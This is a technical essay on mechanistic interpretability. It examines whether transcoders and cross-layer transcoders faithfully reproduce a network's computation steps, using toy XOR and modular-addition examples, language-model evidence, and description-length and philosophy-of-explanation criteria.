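"Faithfulness" can also mean something weaker. Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness loss" for the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. They also measured how much worse the language model's predictions became when the transcoder replaced the MLP. Both tests compare only outputs, not the steps that produce them.

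The steps matter for the main use of transcoders, which is tracing how latents in one layer activate latents in another. Suppose latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later transcoder has encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product is the same for every input, so anyone can read the connection from the weights and treat it as a general rule. SAEs don't allow this, because the MLP between two SAEs responds differently to different inputs. But these weights are the transcoder's, so a rule derived from them holds for the network only if the transcoder is mechanistically faithful.

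### A latent for one input

Olah's example is a network that returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLUs per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For example, if $x_i$ is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the two ReLUs for each coordinate.

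Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent, which adds the following to the output:

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This latent fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. For example, take $\alpha = 10$ and $b = 29$. The first three coordinates of $p$ add up to 3, so the activation is 1. The activation is 0 on any input where those coordinates add up to less than 2.9, and random inputs almost never reach that sum.

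The transcoder still had latents for the first three coordinates, but their directions had rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. For example, a latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$ is 0 on $p$ but correct whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero. This closely resembles feature absorption.

Olah calls the extra latent a "datapoint feature", although the network has no such feature. The network treats $p$ like any other input, and only the transcoder has memorised it. (A latent of this kind would be correct if the network had memorised $p$ too, and Olah thinks it very likely that real models memorise some inputs.)

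The transcoder can memorise an input $p$ that the network has not memorised only if $p$ recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalises active latents. With the extra latent, $p$ needs one active latent instead of three, which reduces the penalty each time $p$ occurs. The total reduction is this amount multiplied by the frequency of $p$. As expected, when Olah varied the frequency and the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint latents formed.

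### Matching the Jacobian

On $p$ itself, the datapoint latent gives the right output. It gives the wrong response to small changes in $p$. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes per small change in each input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the Jacobians of the network and the datapoint latent are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \alpha \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

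If $x_1$ alone rises by 0.01, the network raises its first output by 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged. With $\alpha = 10$, the datapoint latent raises all three outputs by 0.1.

Olah therefore suggests adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive, but for random vectors $v$ the average of

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|_2^2$$

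is the same quantity up to a constant factor, and it is cheap to compute. In the toy model, this "Jacobian matching" removed the datapoint latent. The latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could get around the new penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. The large weights give these latents a large effect on the Jacobian, while the biases can keep their activations close to zero, so they add little to a penalty on the sum of activations. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active latents helps significantly, because a barely active latent then adds nearly as much to the penalty as a strongly active one.

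A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's may not be desirable if the network uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that copied the weak components would be modelling interference. Transcoders should therefore match the Jacobian better, but nobody knows how closely.

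Olah asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's very preliminary results at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim. Its example is enough to establish that a transcoder can memorise something the network hasn't, but the note gives no estimate of how often this happens in language models.

### How closely real transcoders match

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match in one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians, where 1 would be a perfect match up to scale. The latents that closely track single neurons also reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05.

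Superposition makes these figures hard to interpret. Latents for features spread over many neurons should match the Jacobian less well than latents for single neurons, even if both kinds are correct. A low match also doesn't mean a latent has memorised anything. But a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs fairly well and still respond very differently from the MLP to small changes in the input.

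Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLPs with their own most active neurons plus a learned linear correction. This reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without helping to reproduce the model's behaviour.

There is also evidence in favour of transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. These neurons are known units against which to check a dictionary. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE with the same size and sparsity as one of the MLPs. On average, a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest latent in the transcoder and 0.465 with the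 closest in the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity settings and training methods.

Having to reproduce a computation does seem to constrain a dictionary more than having to copy its result. But even under these favourable conditions, the transcoder produced accurate outputs without recovering the network's units. Its normalised squared error was only 0.01, yet its directions were still well short of matching the true ones.

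### Transcoders that write to many layers

Olah points out that a transcoder for one layer can diverge only so far from the network's computation, because its output has to match the network's true activations after each nonlinear step. Similarly, if two sorting algorithms had to have the same memory contents after every operation, they would probably be the same algorithm.

A cross-layer transcoder loosens this constraint. Each of its latents reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for that layer and every later one. In the notation of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $l$ is

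$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer $l'$. A latent in layer 1 can therefore supply part of the output of layer 20 without any latent in between.

Researchers adopted this design because the same feature often appears in many layers. Separate transcoders for each layer each have to relearn it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, and diagrams of the computation fill with copies. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the feature once. Anthropic used such transcoders to trace how its models produce particular answers, and researchers elsewhere have since trained and released their own.

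To trace how a model reaches an answer, researchers build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's outputs instead of the MLPs' outputs. For a single prompt, they keep the original attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. The replacement then matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that its steps are right, because the error terms make up every difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that without these aids, full replacement in an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

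### Two steps in the network, one in the transcoder

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested the design on a network whose steps they had set by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d.

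The network does this in two layers. The first has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then $e$ is 1. If b is 1 and a is −1, then $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both neurons are 0. So $e + f$ is the answer to "a XOR b", and $g + h$ is the answer to "c XOR d". The other layer combines the answers with one neuron:

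$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both answers are true and 0 otherwise. The network keeps the inputs and all five results in separate directions, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final one. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding results.

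The transcoder turned a two-step calculation into something close to a truth table. Someone who traced its connections would conclude that the inputs determine the final answer directly and that the two XORs play no part. But the real network can't compute the answer if we cut the connection between its layers. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their later-layer latents took only the four intermediate results as input, as the real neuron does.

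A simplified version makes the difference easy to calculate. The following four latents are a hand-made illustration and not the ones that Lange and colleagues' transcoder learned. They reproduce only the final result, $i$, and there is one for each choice of the two signs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

Let $s = |a-b|$ and $t = |c-d|$. If every input lies between −1 and 1, then $s$ and $t$ are at most 2, and only the latent whose signs make both differences positive can fire. The four latents therefore add up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t-3)$. The network computes

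$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)-1\big)$$

When $s$ and $t$ are both at least 1, this is also $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t-3)$. When either is below 1, both formulas give 0. So the latents match the network on the 16 original inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1. The latents and the network differ when an input is outside that range, or when someone switches off the intermediate results.

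| Case | Network | Four latents |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = d | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.9, b = −0.9, c = 0.8, d = −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a = 1.5, b = −1, c = d | 0.5 | 0 |
| First row, with e, f, g and h set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Jacobian matching from the inputs to the final result would not detect the shortcut, because two functions that agree throughout a range also have the same slopes there. To detect it, the method would have to compare the layers one at a time, because the network's later layer responds to changes in $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, while these latents take only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as input.

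### Why extra decoder directions cost so little

A shallow replacement usually needs more latents than a deep one. If the network checked ten pairs instead of two, it would need 21 neurons, while the hand-made scheme would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ latents. With twenty pairs, the network would need 41 neurons and the scheme over a million latents. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible for harder problems, in which case a transcoder would have to learn the intermediate steps.

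But sparsity penalties apply to active latents, as with the compound latents discussed earlier, and a cross-layer latent that is already active can write to later layers with little or no increase in the penalty. If training limits the number of active latents, the extra decoder directions don't count toward the limit. The usual alternative is a penalty that also depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector. For $n$ directions of length 1, this length is $\sqrt{n}$. A latent that writes to all 12 layers of GPT-2 small therefore counts as about 3.5, whereas 12 separate latents, each writing to one layer, would count as 12.

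The same arithmetic applies to the XOR network when the input makes the whole expression true. A faithful description needs three active latents, two for the XORs and one for the final result. If the penalty is proportional to length, the three latents have a total penalty of 3, while one latent that writes all three results has a penalty of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

Lange and colleagues propose measuring the length separately for each layer and adding up the results. In this example, that would remove only part of the incentive. The penalty for the single latent would be $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, which is still less than 3, because the latent also combines the two XORs within the first layer. They had not tested the change. One reader who tried it on Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, reported that it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal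 is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training.

The toy experiment does not by itself show that the shortcut is sparser. The network itself has only 1.25 active neurons on average over the 16 inputs, while the trained transcoder had about two active latents. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers rescaled the activations before training, so latents had to fire to produce "false" as well as "true". The experiment shows that training can find the shortcut, but the case for a general bias depends more on the argument about decoder directions.

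### Evidence from language models

If training favors latents that write to many layers, a cross-layer transcoder should use more latents in early layers, because those can write to more of the network. To check this, Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a matched set of ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

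They then traced predictions in Gemma-2-2b, using published transcoders of both kinds. The write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in a caption. Every layer contributed a similar amount to the model's top prediction with ordinary transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. Different groups trained the two sets, so some of this difference may come from their training methods.

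A cross-layer transcoder that works as intended would also produce this pattern. Sometimes several layers act like one large MLP and strengthen the same feature, and the later layers compute nothing new from it. It is then correct to represent the feature once, where it first appears, which leaves fewer latents active in later layers. But in the XOR network, the later layer uses the intermediate results to compute something new. To distinguish the two cases, Lange and colleagues recommend blocking what one layer passes to the next. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably strengthening the same feature. The researchers tested this in the toy network but not in a language model.

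Not all cross-layer transcoders depend so heavily on the first layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active latents per token across the whole model, which training could distribute freely among the layers. The middle layers, whose outputs are hardest to reconstruct, received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 3 still received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. They attribute the extra latents in early layers to the ease of writing to later layers. Their selection rule may also contribute, because it ranks latents by activation multiplied by the joint length of their decoder directions, which favours latents that write to many layers.

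Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible sign of the problem in cross-layer transcoders for two small models. Latents that wrote more to later layers were less similar to any single neuron in the layer they read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They tentatively suggest that the connections to later layers are not faithful. But a feature that several layers compute together would also be spread over many neurons, so the result is equally consistent with cross-layer transcoders working as intended.

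### The word "sell" in the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also describe a case in which the two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a standard text included with much software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2b predicts "sell" with near certainty.

Ordinary transcoders show two groups of latents behind this prediction. One group promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they favour "sell". On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a few memorised corrections for the licence.

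The cross-layer transcoder has latents that promote "sell", but no counterpart was found to the latents for present-tense verbs. Most of the connections led directly back to latents in the first two layers that identify particular words or fire on almost everything. The transcoder therefore represents the model as looking up a memorised sentence.

The latents for present-tense verbs fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from these latents' directions, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change also produced "-ing" forms in a licence the researchers had made up, so the model can't have memorised it.

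This is decent evidence that the model uses something like a general feature for present-tense verbs and that the cross-layer transcoder did not capture it. It is weaker evidence about how the model completes the real licence. The latents did not fire on nine of the 20 suitable prompts, and pushing activations along a direction can change the output even if the model relies mainly on something else. Real lookup is also most plausible for memorised text. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be accurate here, and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the ordinary transcoders.

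One reader objected that the case might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty encourages the transcoder to miss features in the middle layers, and that they were working on more cases. Until more cases are available, the general claim depends on the toy network and the argument about the sparsity penalty.

The usual scores for cross-layer transcoders would not show whether a transcoder had skipped a step in the network's computation. According to Zhuo and colleagues, these scores measure how much of a traced computation goes through latents instead of error terms. The transcoder for the XOR network skipped a step but had no reconstruction error, so there were no error terms to lower its scores.

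### Is faithfulness more than generalisation?

Another reader asked Lange and colleagues to show inputs on which the replacement and the original network give clearly different outputs. The reader suggested trying values other than 1 and −1 because, in the reader's view, faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

One author welcomed the test but thought faithfulness requires more than passing it. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but a description of how one works would still be wrong about the other. The reader was willing to accept that definition, but cared about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

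The hand-made latents show that the suggested test could miss a skipped step. They match the XOR network on every fractional input between −1 and 1, so testing thousands of these values would reveal no difference. An input of 1.5 does reveal one, but it lies outside the range of the original data. If the network never receives such inputs, one could reasonably say that the skipped step doesn't matter for predicting its outputs.

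The difference does matter to anyone who wants to change the network. Setting the intermediate results to zero changes the network's answer from 1 to 0 on an ordinary input, while the four latents still give 1. Researchers often use traced circuits to decide which part of a model to switch off, and here the replacement predicts the wrong result, even though it agrees with the network on every input the network was built for. Likewise, changing a partial sum in multiplication by repeated addition has no exact equivalent in the school method.

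## How correct labels can leave an algorithm unexplained

A transcoder that skips a step describes the network incorrectly. A dictionary can also contain nothing false and still not explain the algorithm, as with the one that has a latent for every four-digit code. Addition modulo 113 is a good example for measuring what such a dictionary leaves out, because the rule is simple and the inputs are few enough to list.

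### A table with 12,769 rows

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means adding them as usual and subtracting 113 if the total is above 112. So 17 and 42 give 59, while 100 and 50 give 37. There are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs.

Suppose a network does this without errors, and a transcoder reproduces its answers with one latent per input. The latent for 17 and 42 fires only when both numbers are present, and its decoder direction writes the answer, 59. It is as specific as a blue-square latent that fires only on blue squares. The label "fires on 17 and 42, outputs 59" is exactly right, and so are the other 12,768 labels.

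Each answer is one of 113 values, so writing it down takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits. All the answers together take about 87,000 bits. A table of random answers would take just as many, so this description doesn't use the rule that the answers follow. Every regularity that someone notices makes the description shorter.

| What someone has noticed | Entries needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,769 | 87,087 |
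| The order of the numbers doesn't matter | 6,441 | 43,929 |
| Only their ordinary sum matters | 225 | 1,535 |
| Sums above 112 drop by 113 | One formula | 72 |

The last figure is for the nine characters `(a+b)%113` at eight bits each, and it assumes that the reader knows the notation.

None of the 12,769 labels mentions addition. A reader may well recognise the sums, but then the reader has supplied the rule. If the answers were random instead of sums, the labels would look much the same and be just as accurate. If the transcoder is trained without 30% of the inputs, it has no latents for those 3,831 rows. The formula still gives their answers, whereas a reader who guessed would be right about once in 113 attempts.

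### What the average score leaves out

The usual way to evaluate a dictionary's labels is to test each one against its own latent and average the results:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of label $i$, such as the share of test inputs on which it correctly predicts whether the latent fires. Every label in the table scores 1, so $S = 1$. A dictionary of 226 latents, one for each value of each number, also has $S = 1$. The number of latents appears only as the divisor, so the average doesn't fall when a dictionary is more than fifty times as large as it needs to be. Deleting 12,000 rows from the table wouldn't lower it either, because the average covers only the latents that remain. (Reconstruction error would reveal the missing rows, but the full table has no reconstruction error.)

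The average also ignores how the latents combine. Getting from "17 in the first position" and "42 in the second position" to 59 requires a rule, and the smaller dictionary's labels don't contain one. A perfect score for those 226 labels therefore shows that they describe the inputs correctly, which is only part of explaining the addition.

Testing labels on new examples normally catches labels that fit only the examples used to write them. It can't help much here because the latent for 17 and 42 fires on a single input, so testing on any other input only checks that the latent stays off.

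### Counting bits

One way to penalise an unnecessarily large table is to rank dictionaries by the length of the whole description. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, lists which latents are active and how strongly. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits.

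With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each activation strength, the list for one token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376.

They also calculate the description length for a lookup table with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give 13,993 bits, but they get this by multiplying the two terms in the brackets. The formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The table's description is therefore still longer than the SAE's, but by much less than the paper states, and it is shorter than that of the raw activations. The comparison also slightly favours the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

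Description length does remove some of the incentive for compound latents. Take two features, A and B, that can each be present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0. To compare lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to send whether it is on:

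$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is how often it fires. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%, and two latents take 0.938 bits per input while three take 0.954. If they occur together on 3% of inputs, three latents take 0.926 bits and are already the shorter choice. The measure therefore discourages compounds mainly when their parts are close to independent, and many features of language are not.

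For addition modulo 113, the same calculation gives about 15.1 bits per input for the table of 12,769 latents, compared with 16.5 for the dictionary of 226. The table takes fewer bits because exactly one value of each number is present at a time, which is also the case in which compounds lower L0.

The calculation leaves out the decoder, where the table stores its 87,000 bits of answers. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition but neglect it in practice because the sender transmits it only once. Spread over a million inputs, the table's answers would add less than 0.1 bit per input. Leaving it out makes sense for sending data, but someone who wants to understand the network has to read the decoder regardless of the number of inputs. Its length should count in full because it is most of the explanation they need.

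They also require that a reader be able to understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. The table meets this condition trivially because only one of its latents is active at a time.

A more promising part of their proposal uses relations between latents to shorten the description. If every bird is an animal, the sender can transmit "bird" only when "animal" is on. The resulting description is always shorter than one with separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", although more latents are active. Minimising description length can therefore favour keeping a general latent active alongside a specific one, whereas a sparsity penalty favours absorption.

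Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that appear in several digits. Larger, sparser dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. The result fits the idea that a good description uses reusable parts, but the experiment doesn't test whether those parts match the steps of a network's computation.

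### Proving how well a network performs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) judges an explanation of a network by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it leads to, and how high a minimum accuracy that proof guarantees.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but like a lookup table, it goes through every case and requires no understanding of how the model works.

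The researchers examined the models and found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest, and the order of the numbers has little effect. The researchers used the model's structure to show that if it is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. A proof that uses this result has far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations.

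| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Minimum accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also approximate parts of the model | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

"Unexplained dimensions" are the free numbers that someone must still measure in the model after granting the proof's assumptions about its structure. The simplest proof has $2^{30}$ of them, one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the $2^{24}$ inputs. The second proof takes about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

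Unlike a count of bits, this method also penalises short explanations that are false. The proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a false simplification lowers the proved accuracy. Some of the shorter proofs treat the matrix that determines attention as if it had only one important direction. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, differences in how closely models fit this assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in proved accuracy.

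A poor result doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, though. Small errors in different parts of a network may not build up in practice, but the bound has to be calculated as if they do unless someone can show otherwise. Gross and colleagues found that approximating several matrices separately gave a useless bound, even though the combined approximation was quite accurate. They also report that these proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the models. Nobody has yet extended the method to much larger models and obtained useful bounds.

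For addition modulo 113, the dictionary with one latent per input does not shorten the proof, because checking each row against the network means running the network on every input.

### What makes an explanation deep

Philosophers of science have proposed standards for explanation that apply to neural networks and other systems. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) argues that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so that we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. A formula that predicts a plant's height from its water and fertiliser does this to some extent. An explanation is deeper if it holds under more changes to the system. The formula is a shallow explanation because it holds only under limited conditions, and fails if, for example, the plant gets a whole season's water on the last day.

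By this standard, each label in the table is shallow, because "fires on 17 and 42, outputs 59" does not give the output for 18 and 42. The complete table is harder to fault because, like the formula, it gives the right output however we change the inputs.

The formula and the table differ when we change something other than the inputs. Hitchcock and Woodward compare Galileo's law of falling bodies, which holds near the Earth's surface, with Newton's laws, which include the planet's mass and radius and so also work for Mars. They think making such background conditions explicit is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. The formula for modular addition includes the modulus, so we can replace 113 with 97, while the table would need new entries throughout. But we can't predict from either description what would happen if someone switched off a neuron. An explanation of the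 network itself would have to include its intermediate steps.

We can't judge an explanation only by how many such questions it lets us answer, because a full list of the network's weights lets us answer more of them than any summary does. In Philip Kitcher's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, science explains by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, which reduces the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. The table leaves us with 12,769 such facts.

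Kitcher wants patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict which arguments fit them. The table also uses only one pattern, "find the row and read the answer", but that pattern is not stringent because it fits any function, whereas adding and subtracting 113 fits this one.

Hitchcock and Woodward object that unification can reward the wrong kind of generality. They imagine one neural circuit found in both snails and humans and another found in a single species of snail. We don't understand the first circuit better just because more animals have it. The objection also applies to dictionaries. A latent explains an output by showing what the output depends on, so a latent that fires in many contexts is not automatically a better explanation than one that fires in few.

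### Applying these standards to interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, combine these ideas with several others into a list of virtues for judging interpretability methods. They want such a list partly because two research teams published apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

They test the list on what they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the calculations that a network performs on an input. It is accurate, precise and causal, and anyone can check it, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is highly complex and treats every input independently. The table has the same two faults, and it also doesn't record the network's steps.

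They call the ability to explain several observations together "co-explanation", and they define it for observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and an explanation $E$ as

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2, \ldots \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

This formula doesn't distinguish the table from the rule "add modulo 113". Given either one, every answer has probability 1, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Any explanation that predicts each observation with certainty gets 0, including the ones we would most like to call unifying.

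Other items on the list are better at distinguishing the rule from the table. Simplicity favors the rule, which takes 72 bits to describe, while the table takes 87,000. Fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data collected later, distinguishes them if some rows were missing at first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to fit contrary evidence. If the network answered 60 for 17 and 42, someone could correct one row of the table and leave the rest unchanged, but the answer would contradict the rule.

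They observe that most interpretability methods don't try to explain many behaviours with the same building blocks. SAEs do this to some extent, because one dictionary has to describe all the activations in a layer. They also say that description length has solved the problems of unwanted feature splitting, choosing a dictionary size and the lack of a unique explanation. That is too strong for the evidence, which consists of toy calculations and one experiment on images of digits. The calculation for modular addition is a counterexample to the claim about splitting.

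### Is complexity only a cost in effort?

Olah calls a lack of simplicity "more of a tax" on understanding and considers it less serious than unfaithfulness. People can still learn true things from a needlessly complex transcoder if it captures the network's real mechanisms.

The distinction is sound, but reading the table can take too long to be practical. At ten seconds per row, the table for two numbers takes about 35 hours to read. The table for three numbers has 1.4 million rows and takes over 160 days without a break, and the table for four takes more than fifty years. Each added number makes the formula only two characters longer.

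The two problems can also occur together. The table records the network's answers correctly, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the network adds all pairs of numbers with the same few parts, because then the network has no separate unit for 17 and 42. The labels are still correct, but only about the transcoder's latents. Olah's defence applies only if the network computes its answers the way the dictionary describes.

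Comparing activations is not enough to show that an explanation captures the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network would count as faithful by this definition, since it reconstructed both layers perfectly. But they also say that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal mechanisms step by step, and the transcoder fails this stricter condition because it skips the step between the layers.

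Another defence of the table is that people often don't need the whole algorithm. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one wrong answer may only need to find the latent responsible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly support this argument. They write that the right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for, and that a safety guarantee may need more precision than rough steering. Hitchcock and Woodward also allow that a shallow explanation can be a real one.

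A local account seems to be enough to diagnose a single wrong output, as long as the latent corresponds to something in the network, but it can be a poor guide to how far the problem extends. Suppose the network answers 60 for 17 + 42, and a latent for that pair writes the 60. The latent locates the error, but doesn't show whether the network will also get 18 + 42 wrong. It might if it uses shared parts for both sums, and then correcting the transcoder's latent won't identify which part of the network to repair.

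Preferring short descriptions calls for the same caution, because a short description can be false. Suppose the network gets 128 of the 12,769 sums wrong, about 1%. "It adds modulo 113" is then false for those inputs, but we can correct it by listing the exceptions. Each exception takes about 20.5 bits, 13.6 to identify the input and 6.8 to give the answer. The rule and its exceptions take about 2,700 bits, still far less than the table, and they remain shorter than the table until the network gets about a third of the sums wrong.

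Compression isn't the same as understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file can be much smaller than the original without being easier to understand. The formula for modular addition is short and easy to read, but it describes the task and not necessarily the steps a network takes. Trained networks often do modular addition with waves and angles, so someone who took the formula as the algorithm might look for a step that subtracts 113 and never find it. If a network had memorised all 12,769 answers, a table of those answers would be a better account of how it works than the formula.

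## When the network itself works like a lookup table

Some networks store answers one at a time, and a dictionary with one latent per answer describes these networks correctly. Often a network has to store answers this way. No rule gives the birthplace of a particular footballer or the next line of a particular poem, so a language model that gets these right must have stored them. But a sparse dictionary can contain the same kind of latents even when the network has no such list.

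### Networks that store their training examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the same small network can store either examples or features, depending on how much data it is trained on. The network had to compress each input into two dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each input had 10,000 possible features, about ten of them active.

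With few training examples, the network spaced the examples evenly around a circle, while the directions for the features were scattered irregularly. With many examples, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. At intermediate numbers of examples, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell.

A circle can hold a lookup table because a threshold can separate neighbouring points. Suppose $T$ examples have no features in common, and their vectors have length $r$ and are evenly spaced. The dot product of a vector with itself is $r^2$, and with its nearest neighbour it is $r^2\cos(360^\circ/T)$. If the network's bias subtracts the second number, only the correct example stays above zero, with a value of

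$$r^2\big(1-\cos(360^\circ/T)\big)$$

For this to equal 1, $r$ must be about 2.3 for ten examples and 22.5 for a hundred. Two dimensions can therefore hold a long list, but the network needs larger weights as the list grows.

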